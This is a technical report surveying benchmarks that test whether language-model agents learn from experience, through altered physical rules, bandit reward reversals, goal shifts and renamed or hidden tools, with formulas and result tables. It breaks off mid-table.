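$$p(r\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)=\frac{p(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}p(r')\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid r')}$$

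Each $p(o_i\mid r)$ is the probability of result $o_i$ if $r$ holds, given the action taken. The difficulty of a task is the smallest $n$ at which the probability of the true rule reaches, say, 95%. Two versions match if they have the same difficulty. Difficulty depends on the list of possible rules, so the tester has to use the same list for both versions.

Swapping the roles of objects within a task often makes the new version exactly as hard as the original. Say a red door can be opened by only one of three keys, which are red, blue and green, and the right key never fails. An ideal learner needs at most two tries to know which key is right, whichever it is. Making the blue key the right one instead of the red key therefore makes the task no harder, except for an agent that expects the colours to match. If such an agent needs three or four tries, the extra tries measure how strongly it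 held that expectation.

Several other benchmarks control part of the difficulty. One is NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, which contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the designers alter well-known laws while keeping the physical units consistent, and they vary the complexity of the hidden equation separately from that of the surrounding system. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reports that each area combines three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of system complexity. A tester can therefore compare laws at the same level, although two equations at that level may need different numbers of observations. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) scores NewtonBench more leniently than SciGame's strict standard would, accepting a formula with the right form even if its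 constants are wrong.

*PhysGym* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) can keep the physical law the same and remove the clues to it. At the first of its four levels, the agent receives a full description of the physical problem and could in theory deduce the answer. At the second, it loses the context but keeps the descriptions of the variables, and at the fourth, it has to find the equation with almost no background. A learner with no knowledge of physics would find every level equally hard, because the equation and the available experiments do not change. A drop in score from one level to the next would show how much the agent relied on the clues, but not whether it can overcome a false expectation.

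*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and colleagues, 2026) objects that most interactive physics tests only change the parameters of known laws and tell the agent which variables matter. In its simulated worlds, test particles move under unusual force laws, and the score depends partly on how well the agent predicts the motion of new particles. Recall is less useful in these worlds, but they are not paired with familiar worlds of equal difficulty. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes both kinds of world, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the real and parallel settings use different procedures for observation and scoring, so a difference in scores could come from the procedures rather than the laws. The paper also reports that agents do not consistently submit the best law they have produced, so an agent can score low even when it has found the rule.

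### Noticing that a rule has changed

SciGame's instructions warn the agent that its world may not follow familiar laws. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 models explore simulated rooms of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns, without that warning or an assigned task. Fourteen rooms each had one altered law, and a fifteenth followed ordinary physics. To be credited with a discovery, a model had to identify the correct law and have recorded experiments that supported it. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

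Agents sometimes missed a law because they did not investigate unexpected events. In one room, a steady force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing a movable object paused it for ten time units. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again and carried on with its planned tests, whereas Astra stopped to investigate and found the law. When the researchers gave Astra a task, a warning and a clue for each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

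The score depends on both finding a law and justifying it. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had enough experimental support. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge, another language model, rejected 36.1% of all reports for inventing altered laws or explaining ordinary behaviour without sufficient evidence. An unaltered room is a necessary control because an agent that suspects a changed rule everywhere will sometimes be right.

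### Beliefs that an agent can revise

A rule can also change after the agent has learned it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that stores what it learns as claims of the form "under condition C, action A has result Y". The system forms a claim when an outcome contradicts its prediction, or when it needs an answer to make a decision. In most of the tests, a claim can guide later plans only after it has been supported by at least two attempts and two different sets of objects. The system narrows or removes a claim when it finds counterexamples. The control, Frozen World Model, uses the same language model to predict and act but has no learned rules. The language model's weights stay fixed in both systems.

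The researchers first used environments that mostly work as a language model expects. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the system with Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 66.4% of 134 tasks, compared with 42.5% for the control. When both also received records from earlier tasks, the scores were 68.7% and 57.5%, so ordinary memory could provide part of the benefit of the rules. The gains came mostly from details that the model had wrong or incomplete, for instance that an agent must stand at the open fridge to cool a mug.

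The MiniGrid task used rules that contradicted what an agent would expect. The agent had to unlock a door, enter the next room and lift a box within 24 steps. The key that matched the door's colour never worked. The blue key worked for the first 20 attempts and the green key for the next 20, and the switch was not announced. Two harder versions each added another unexpected rule.

| Rules, besides the misleading key | Control, before → after the switch | EvoBelief, before → after the switch |
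|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% → 50.0% | 83.3% → 78.3% |
| The box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% → 0% | 61.7% → 95.0% |
| The door needs a second, empty-handed action to open | 1.7% → 0% | 78.3% → 81.7% |

The control did no worse after the switch because it had carried nothing over from earlier attempts. A silent change can only disrupt an agent that has learned the old rule. This disruption appeared in one EvoBelief run, where the blue-key rule failed in attempts 21 and 22, the system succeeded again in attempt 24, and it confirmed the green-key rule in attempt 26. EvoBelief's high scores after the switch also reflect earlier learning, since the other rules stayed the same and it had already used attempts to find them by experiment.

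On new layouts of the two harder versions, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of attempts and the control solved 1.3%. When the researchers also swapped the names of all colours and rooms, the scores were 80.8% and 7.1%, so the system did not depend on those names. Removing either its active experiments or the learned rules in its planner reduced its success on the original layouts from 79.2% to 0.4%. Requiring independent confirmation of a rule made little difference. A version that acted on a rule after one supporting case solved 68.3% of attempts, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues report this as a null result and note that the games are deterministic, so a single observation is unlikely to be misleading.

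These results show that the whole system learned, but they are weaker evidence that its language model did. In MiniGrid, ordinary code turns observations into rules, checks them and plans with them. The part of the language model that chooses actions never receives the rules, so the improvement is not in-context reinforcement learning. The control scored near zero, but it kept no record between attempts and had only 24 steps in each, so its score doesn't show that the language model cannot learn these rules. A fairer test of the model would put the full record in its input and let it choose every action. WorldEvolver, a rival system that keeps experience between attempts, solved none of the attempts in the version with the shut door and 16.7% after the switch in the version with the two-step door. It also scored below the control when the only difficulty was the misleading key, so its own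 design may have lowered its scores.

### A procedure for altering one rule

The door and keys can serve as a template for a test in which the agent keeps its full history and chooses every action itself.

1. Choose one rule that decides whether the agent succeeds, and ask the agent what it expects before it acts. The altered rule is counterfactual only if it contradicts that answer.
2. Build three versions by swapping roles. In the familiar version the red key opens the red door, and in the counterfactual version the blue key does. In a neutral version the door is white, so no key matches it. Comparing both of the others with the neutral version separates the help that an expectation gives from the harm it does.
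3. Keep the goal, instructions, layout, step limit and form of the observations the same. Vary which key works in the neutral version, so that a fixed habit of trying one colour first cannot pass for knowledge.
4. Calculate how many observations an ideal learner needs in each version, and change the task until the numbers agree. If the tester supplies the observations, check that they distinguish the possible rules.
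5. Run the told-rule control. If the agent scores much lower in one version even when it knows the rule, acting on that rule is harder, and the versions do not yet match.
6. Hide the rule and run each version with and without a record of earlier attempts. Plot success against the number of observations, and count separately the mistakes that follow the old rule.

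## Reversing or shifting the reward

A tester can also keep the environment's rules the same and change only what earns the reward. In a *reversal*, the tester swaps the rewards for two actions without telling the agent. In a *goal shift*, the tester starts rewarding a different result, which the agent may already know how to achieve.

### A slot machine that swaps its arms

The standard reversal test uses a two-armed bandit. One arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After, say, 50 choices, the two rates swap without warning. Psychologists call each choice and its outcome a trial. In this report's terms, a trial is a one-move attempt, and the whole series is a run. The arms have names such as "left" and "right" that are unrelated to which one pays more. If the tester also picks the better arm at random for each run, a reliable preference for that arm before the swap must come from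 the outcomes.

The basic measure is the number of trials between the swap and the agent's switch to the newly better arm. An agent may try the other arm once and come back, so it helps to count a switch only after three choices of the new arm in a row. If an agent never switches, the tester measures persistence, the share of choices that still go to the old arm in, say, the 20 trials after the swap. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026), a study of human players, also records how often a player repeats a choice after a win and after a loss. A player who keeps repeating choices after losses is not responding to them.

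If the run contains several reversals, the tester can compare how quickly the agent adapts to early and late ones. An agent that gets faster has learned something about the game beyond which arm is currently better. A run without reversals shows how often the agent changes arms anyway.

### How fast an ideal learner switches

Suppose a learner knows the two rates and believes there is a 1 in 50 chance that the arms have swapped. The odds of a swap are then 1 to 49. A loss on the formerly good arm has a probability of 80% if the arms have swapped and 20% if they have not, so each loss multiplies the odds by 4. Each win divides them by 4. After $L$ losses and $W$ wins on that arm,

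$$\text{odds of a swap} = \frac{4^{\,L-W}}{49}$$

When losses lead wins by two, the odds of a swap are 16 to 49, a probability of 25%. When they lead by three, the odds are 64 to 49, or 57%, and the other arm becomes the better choice. After a swap, the old arm loses on 80% of trials and wins on 20%, so the lead grows by an average of 0.6 per trial. The learner needs $3/0.6 = 5$ trials on average to reach a lead of three.

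This calculation starts at the moment of the swap and leaves out any further reversal. A learner that allows for a 1 in 50 chance of reversal on every trial also switches after three straight losses. It takes slightly fewer trials on average, between four and five, because a lucky win just after the swap sets it back less.

By the same arithmetic, if earlier reversals have taught an agent to expect a swap with probability 1 in 10, it needs only two more losses than wins, and the average time to switch falls to 3.3 trials. A slow switch is reasonable when the arms are harder to tell apart. If they give rewards 60% and 40% of the time, each loss multiplies the odds of a swap by only 1.5, so the learner needs ten more losses than wins, which takes 50 trials on average. If a tester stops 20 trials after such a swap, even an ideal learner will still be choosing the old arm in most runs.

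### A habit that looks like learning

An agent can pass a reversal test without estimating anything. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, it repeats its last choice after a win and changes arms after a loss. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) credits Robbins with proposing this as an early strategy for bandit problems. On the 80/20 machine, an agent using it leaves the old arm after an average of 1.25 trials, compared with five for the ideal learner. But it also leaves the good arm after every loss, so in a stable period it earns 0.68 per trial, while an agent that stays on the better arm earns 0.80.

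The reward probabilities determine how visible this weakness is. If the better arm gives a reward with probability $p$ and the worse one with probability $q$, an agent with this habit chooses the better arm a fraction $(1-q)/\big((1-p)+(1-q)\big)$ of the time.

| Arms pay | Habit's time on the better arm | Habit's reward per trial | Reward for staying on the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
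| 90% and 60% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 40% and 10% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.40 |

A 100/0 schedule cannot expose the habit, because one loss proves that the arms have swapped and switching immediately is the best response. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) used this schedule with 32 people and three macaques. The people switched arms after 96.2% of unrewarded choices and the macaques after 70.7%. A schedule on which both arms usually lose, such as 40/10, exposes the habit best, because an agent with the habit keeps switching between them.

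The alternative to the habit is *value learning*, in which the agent keeps a running estimate $V$ of what each arm pays. After each reward $r$, it adjusts the estimate for the arm it chose:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the latest outcome counts. If the estimates start at 0.8 for the old arm and 0.2 for the other, then with $\alpha = 0.5$, successive losses lower the old arm's estimate to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent switches after the third loss. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it switches after the seventh. With $\alpha = 1$, only the latest outcome counts, which is almost the same as win-stay, lose-shift.

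A tester can separate the two by comparing how the agent responds to losses that follow different histories. A value learner with a moderate learning rate keeps its choice after one loss that follows a string of wins but switches after several losses in a row, whereas an agent following the habit switches after every loss. The tester can also look for the learning rate that makes the agent's recorded choices most probable. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for human and animal data. Real agents may match neither pattern exactly. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), no model followed one fixed strategy in every task, although on average 78% to 91% of the models' decisions matched a strategy based on recent outcomes.

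### Reflection-Bench

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the 80/20 test to 16 models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The arms swapped reward rates once, after trial 20 of 40. Most models played under three prompt styles, giving 44 combinations of model and style. The score compares how often the agent chose an arm in its last five choices with that arm's true reward rate, and a perfect match is scored 100.

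Players that chose at random averaged 56.5, and 95% of them scored below 67.9. Of the 44 combinations, 27 beat that threshold. The highest score was 78.9, by the mid-sized open model Qwen-2.5-32B. Five combinations scored below 50, and their choices showed beliefs that did not adapt to the swap. Li and colleagues report that most models used win-stay, lose-shift, which they interpret as a sign of local adaptation.

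The score overrates win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that always chose the better arm would have an error of 0.2 throughout a stable period, because it would choose that arm 100% of the time while the arm gave a reward 80% of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift collects less reward, but its error averages only about 0.13 because it chooses the better arm 80% of the time. A high score is therefore evidence that a model reacted to rewards, but not that it estimated each arm's reward rate. Total reward, or the response to a single loss after many wins, would be a better measure.

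In a harder version, the arms paid out 70% and 30% of the time. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning beat the threshold in nine of 16 cases on the easier version, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on the harder one. Much of this drop may come from the test. An ideal learner that starts with odds of 1 to 49 needs 12.5 trials on average to switch on the harder version. If that version also left only 20 trials after the swap, even this learner would have chosen the wrong arm in most of them.

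Li and colleagues also used a card-sorting task in which the agent must work out from feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number. The rule changed every 12 trials without notice. Average accuracy was 80% under the first rule, shape, then 44% under colour and 26% under number. When shape became correct again, accuracy rose to 76%. The models kept returning to shape, but because shape came first, the design cannot distinguish between a preference for the first rule they learned and a default from training. Starting some runs with colour or number would separate these explanations.

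### A test the model may have read about

Reversal learning is a well-known task. Zhu and colleagues cite many studies in neuroscience, psychology and medicine that use bandits, some of which reshuffle the rewards during the experiment. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of such experiments, and the prompt in Reflection-Bench described the task as "a two-arm bandit game". A model that recognises the test may expect a swap from the start and react to the first few losses. That would be task identification, because the model would use the outcomes only to detect when the swap had happened.

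The easiest remedy is to reword the task. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) presents a bandit without reversals as a story about a space explorer who chooses between two planets to look for gold coins. As with the crate and the crowbar, a lower reversal score under such a story would suggest recall, but an unchanged score would not rule it out.

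An unusual schedule is harder to handle with a recalled strategy. For instance, three arms could give a reward on 80%, 50% and 20% of pulls, and then switch to 20%, 50% and 80%. An agent that responds to a fall in reward by moving to the arm with the second-best record will stay with the 50% arm. To find the new best arm, it has to try the one that used to be worst.

Reversals that follow a pattern test more, because the agent can learn to switch before it loses. In another game in Reflection-Bench, one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, and they swapped every two trials for 20 blocks. After the first block, win-stay, lose-shift loses the first trial of each block and wins the second, so it earns about half the available rewards, no more than random choice. An agent that had found the pattern would win every trial, but all the models kept making errors, and most relied on win-stay,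 lose-shift.

Twenty blocks should have been enough to detect the pattern. A learner might start with a 1% probability that the arms swap every two trials, and otherwise expect a 50% chance of a swap after each trial. A block of exactly two trials is certain under the pattern and has a 25% probability under random swaps, so each block multiplies the odds in favor of the pattern by 4. After four blocks, or eight trials, the odds rise from 1:99 to 256:99. These models either assigned such a pattern a far lower prior probability or did not keep track of the evidence. Success would have been good evidence that a model learned the interval between swaps during the run, since the prompt gave no hint of it.

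A model can also do poorly on a reversal task after training on similar ones. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, including a bandit task with several reversals. The two arms gave rewards 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swapped after trial 50. Each model played with 32 random seeds. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better arm. With some seeds it never switched, and with others it wavered between the arms as if choosing at random. The original Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters switched more clearly.

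Centaur had nevertheless done better than Llama at predicting the next choice in records of a simulated value learner. Namazova and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a model that mostly repeats the previous choice. It predicts nearly every trial in another player's record correctly, because players rarely change arms, but when it plays by itself, it stays on the same arm after the reversal. A reversal test is therefore informative only if the agent makes its own choices and sees their results.

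### Why an agent may stay with the old arm

An agent that learns from experience can keep choosing the old arm after a swap, so persistence alone does not show recall. For example, an agent might choose whichever arm has the higher average over its whole record. If it has won 40 of 50 trials on the old arm and its average for the other arm is 50%, it needs about 50 more trials after the swap before the old arm's average falls to the same level. The agent uses every outcome, but it is slow to switch because it gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones.

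An agent may also repeat the most frequent action in its history regardless of reward. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, call this *frequency bias*. They used a random player to generate histories of a ten-armed bandit, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for the next choice. The model with 2 billion parameters picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the model with 27 billion. After 50 trials on the better arm, a small model may therefore keep choosing it after the swap just because its name appears so often in the transcript. A tester can check this by dictating the choices before the swap so that both arms appear equally often. If the agent no longer persists with the old arm, frequency bias was the likely cause.

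The larger model had a different weakness, which Schmied and colleagues call *greediness*. It favoured the best action it had already tried and neglected the others. In games with ten arms and 50 steps, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only about 65% of the arms, even when it could reason in writing before each choice. The researchers then asked it to work out a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried arms. Its calculation gave the right arm 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it still chose the best arm among those it had tried. So an agent can also stick with a familiar choice when its own reasoning contains the right answer, and a tester should read the reasoning as well as count the choices.

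Newer models can change arms just as rarely. Wang, Ward and Zhang ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on bandits that never reversed, with 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, human players in earlier work divided their choices about equally. Under the least random setting, the models chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini changed arms after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

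When a 75/25 machine reverses, its better arm drops to a 25% chance of reward. If the models then switched arms as rarely as they did when both arms had a 25% chance, DeepSeek and Gemini would need about 44 trials on average to leave that arm and GPT-4.1 about 15, while an ideal learner with starting odds of 1 to 49 needs eight. This projection is rough, because two equally poor arms give an agent no reason to switch, whereas it might notice a sudden fall from 75%. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without any reasoning. Wang, Ward and Zhang leave bandits that change over time to future work.

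In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), models sorted customer questions and other short texts into as many as 150 categories and were told only whether each of their own answers was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of 77 banking categories rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Accuracy barely improved when the rewards were removed, or inverted so that right answers counted as wrong. The gain therefore came from the rewards and not from seeing more questions of the same kind. Models also improved when meaningless labels replaced the category names, so simple recall is an unlikely explanation.

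These gains depended on a harness that kept successes and discarded failures. When given the complete record, the models did not learn effectively, and Monea and colleagues conclude that they have trouble learning from their mistakes. This is a serious problem in a reversal test, because the first sign of a swap is a loss. The harness would make the problem worse by deleting the new losses and keeping the old wins, so the agent would have no record of the change.

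Written notes carry a similar risk. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that a summary turns many observations into confident advice, which may remain in the context after it has become wrong. The survey recommends that anyone who claims this kind of learning compare different ways of managing the agent's memory. In a reversal test, the tester could run the same model with the full transcript, with only recent trials and with its own notes. If the model keeps following the old strategy only when it uses its notes, the problem is how the agent keeps its history.

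### Results from 2026

No two-armed reversal test of a 2026 frontier model is known, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from a more complicated task in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026), a benchmark of 256 simulated decision problems in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The agent sees a case described by several numbers and picks one of four actions, ranked from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and whether a high value calls for a stronger or weaker action. The agent can invent test cases and see how much each action would earn. Partway through, the rule swaps one of the numbers that matter for another and reverses the effect of a third. The instructions do not mention this change.

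The main score is 0 for choosing at random and 100 for always making the best choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9, the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 35.1. In a control without the change, the eight models scored 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek scored 14.7 points higher, GPT-6 Sol hardly any higher, and the weakest models less than 1 point higher. The change had little effect on the weakest models because, like the control in EvoBelief, they had hardly learned the old rule.

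GPT-6 Sol's result is more encouraging, because it had clearly learned something and its score fell little when the rule changed. But the score covers cases from both before and after the change, so it understates the drop. When Wang, Lai and colleagues asked the agents which parts of the rule had changed, GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6% and Gemini 63.7% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented changes. Even the best models therefore adapted without fully knowing what was different. Because one factor reversed while another was replaced, we can't tell from these results how the models would handle a reversal alone.

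### Changing the goal

After a reversal, the agent needs new evidence because its record no longer shows which action earns the reward. It may not need any after a goal shift, in which the tester keeps the dynamics the same and tells the agent that a different result now earns the reward. An agent that has learned the dynamics should be able to plan for the new goal without exploring again, while one that has learned only which action earns the reward has to start over.

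A simple version uses three levers, each of which lights a different lamp: red, green or blue. The tester assigns the colours at random for every run. At first, only lighting the red lamp earns a reward. After the agent has pulled every lever, the tester announces that only the blue lamp now earns one. An agent that remembers what each lever does pulls the right one immediately. An agent that stored only the value of each lever returns to the lever for the red lamp or begins to experiment. An agent that had never tried the levers would have a one in three chance of picking correctly, so a success rate well above that on the first pull after the announcement, over many runs, is evidence that the agent learned which lever lights which lamp.

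In a larger environment, the tester can count the moves an agent takes to reach the new goal. Suppose the shortest route takes 8 moves, a newcomer needs 30, and the experienced agent needs 10. The experienced agent has saved 20 of a possible 22 moves. If it saves as many after the tester erases its record, the saving came from something other than experience, such as an easier starting position.

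The agent must have had the chance to learn what the new goal requires. A greedy agent might find the red lamp on its first pull and never try the other levers. It would then fail after the shift from lack of experience rather than an inability to plan. The tester can prevent this by making the agent pull each lever once. Announcing the new goal also matters, because an agent that has to discover it from rewards faces a second problem at the same time. If the levers were marked with the colours of their lamps, even an agent that had never pulled them would succeed.

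*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports a related test of four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models first chose between slot machines in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and saw what every machine in the group paid. They then chose between machines from different groups, without further feedback. A machine that paid well might have been grouped with one that paid even more, so an agent that remembered only which machine in each group paid the most would undervalue it.

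With a plain record of the payouts, the models made the best choice in 74.6% of training trials and 77.1% of new pairings. When each round also included a sentence comparing the payouts, training accuracy rose to 81.5% but accuracy on new pairings fell to 73.4%. The comparisons seem to have led the models to focus more on which machine had won and less on how much each had paid. All the payouts were still in the prompt, but the models used them poorly.

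This experiment always asked for the highest earnings, so it tested whether knowledge carries over to new choices but not whether an agent can pursue a new goal. The tester could turn it into a goal-shift test by asking, after the same training, for the machine that pays least. The record would already show which machine that is, so an agent that had learned what each machine pays would need no further trials.

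## Hiding or changing what tools do

An agent acts through *tools*, functions that the harness runs when the agent calls them by name. Most tools come with a short description and a list of *parameters*, the inputs they need. If a tool is named `read_file` and has a parameter `file_path`, a language model can predict what to supply and what the tool will return before first calling it, because its training data contain many similar functions. An agent that finds a password with this tool may have learned nothing about the tool during the task. A tester can remove these clues, or make them false, without changing the goal or the reward.

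### Four changes to a tool

| Change | What the agent can still use | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| New name, same description | An accurate description | The agent did not depend on the old name |
| Hidden name, description and parameters | Error messages and results | The agent worked out from results what each name does, perhaps by matching it to a known tool |
| Altered function, same name | The new description, or results that contradict the old one | The agent gave this evidence more weight than its expectation |
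| Change of name or function during a run | Its own record, now partly out of date | The agent noticed the change and corrected its record |

If the tester deletes a tool's old name, the next call to that name fails. If the tester gives the name to another tool, or alters the function behind it, the call may return the wrong result without an error. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects such silent changes from real software updates, including one after which a program printed a priority level as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH". It also cites earlier work in which agents noticed plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. An agent can therefore fail after a silent change because it did not notice the change, even if it could have learned the new behaviour.

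Renaming mostly causes mistakes that are easy to detect. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested renamed parameters, outdated examples in descriptions and extra tools the task did not need. An automatic check could detect all 45 of the main model's resulting failures on one benchmark and 20 of 22 on another.

### Old names after training

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues changed only the names of actions in 16 environments from two agent benchmarks. Trajectory-SFT trains a model to imitate recorded attempts at a task, usually by a stronger model. The researchers replaced the action names first with synonyms ("navigate to" for "go to") and then with meaningless labels such as "z1". The action descriptions stayed accurate, so an agent could succeed by reading them, without trial and error.

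The table gives results for two models on SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The last column counts calls to names that no longer existed.

| Model | Score, original names | Score, synonyms | Score, meaningless names | Old-name calls per task (synonyms / meaningless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 3.69 / 6.70 |
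| Gemma3-4B, before training | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 0.15 / 0.01 |
| Gemma3-4B, after training | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 13.22 / 14.27 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original names, but by only 12 with synonyms and 9 with meaningless names. Some of what the model learned about the tasks still helped when the names changed, but more than half of the gain depended on the original names.

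The calls that used old names are stronger evidence of retrieval than the lower scores. In a household task, a trained agent wrote "go to desk 1", and the environment returned a message that "go to" was invalid and the agent should use "navigate to". The agent then wrote "go to drawer 1", still using the name from training even though both the description and the correction were in its input.

Models without the extra training almost never called old names, except in a database task. The "name" in that task was the standard label that opens a block of SQL code, and Gemma3-4B without the extra training used the old label 6.91 times per task after the researchers had replaced it with a synonym. Models see this label constantly in pre-training, so even a model without the extra training had already learned to use it.

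Gu and colleagues also measured preference directly by letting the old name and its synonym both work. If an agent uses the old names $n_{\text{old}}$ times in a task and the new ones $n_{\text{new}}$ times, its *interface reliance* over $K$ tasks is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

A value of 1 means no preference, and the added 1s keep the ratio finite when an agent never uses one of the names. On SciWorld, training raised the value from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. The measure misses some kinds of dependence. AgentLM-70b, another model trained on recorded attempts, had a value of 0.93 on an online shopping task, showing no preference for the old names. Yet its score on that task fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the names, and to 0 when meaningless names did.

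Meaningless names can also make a task harder for reasons that have little to do with this kind of training. On the same shopping task, GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had not trained, scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with meaningless names. A tester should therefore compare each trained model with its untrained version under the same names.

### Names that contradict descriptions

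A familiar tool name can also mislead the agent. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on map queries and calculations, then altered the tools. In their "semantic trap", they kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. Compared with the unaltered tasks, the trap lowered accuracy by 29.8 points before this training and by 50.4 points after 800 steps of imitation training. The researchers also changed what some tools calculated, for instance from multiplying by 0.5 to multiplying by 0.1, and updated the descriptions. The imitation-trained model tended to go back to the old number. A version trained by reinforcement learning did better with both changes, but neither version did well when the researchers reversed the required order of two tools.

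*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 kinds of disturbance on 21 models, most of them small. Typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about the tools, such as a wrong tool whose name ended in "Fast" or "Budget", reduced it by roughly 40%, and errors during execution by about 30%. One of these execution errors is a message that a parameter is no longer valid. It appears only on the first call, and a model earns full credit by trying again with the right tool, so the test measures persistence more than learning.

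These experiments show how strongly a name can trigger a strategy. They provide less evidence about learning from experience, because an agent that reads the current descriptions carefully has little left to discover.

### Twenty-eight tools without names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) also removes the tools' descriptions. Its simulated computer has 28 tools for jobs such as listing directories, decoding text and testing network connections. At the start of each run, every tool gets a random name such as `fn_3d8a` and generic parameter names such as `arg_0`. Its output labels are also meaningless, and two random tokens stand for success and failure. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong parameters, an error message lists the correct ones. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the run keep their plain names.

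A run consists of five tasks with one continuous record and a limit of 100 actions per task. In one task, for example, the agent has to find an encrypted file, decode it and decrypt it. Each task needs four tools and a submission, so a perfect agent takes five actions. The researchers gave 15 models 20 runs in each condition, including a plain control with ordinary names. They then added three disturbances to the hidden names:

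- *Drift* moves seven of the 28 tools to different names between tasks.
- *Timeouts* make 15% of valid calls fail at random.
- A *time limit* gives the agent ten actions to finish after it has triggered certain steps, or the environment resets.

The table shows the share of runs in which a model solved all five tasks.

| Model | Plain names | Hidden names | + drift | + timeouts | + time limit | + all three |
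|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

With plain names, most models used 25 to 27 actions for five tasks that need 25, so they hardly had to explore. When the names were hidden, three of the 15 models still finished every run, but nine finished two runs or fewer.

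A low score here does not always mean that a model was unable to learn. Whenever GPT-5.4 failed, it had ended the run itself with actions remaining. At a low reasoning level, Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave up in all nine of its failed runs, but at a high level it completed all 20 runs. Also testing the models without the command to end the run would help separate giving up from inability.

The combined condition is also harder than you would expect from its parts. A task takes five actions when the agent knows every tool, so searching for a moved tool can easily use up a ten-action limit. The agent may start again after the reset, but each restart uses more of its 100 actions.

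### Evidence of learning, and its limit

The number of actions per task shows the learning more directly than the completion rate does. These figures are averages at a high level of reasoning, excluding runs that the agent ended early.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no drift | Gemini 3.1 Pro, drift | Claude Sonnet 5, no drift | Claude Sonnet 5, drift |
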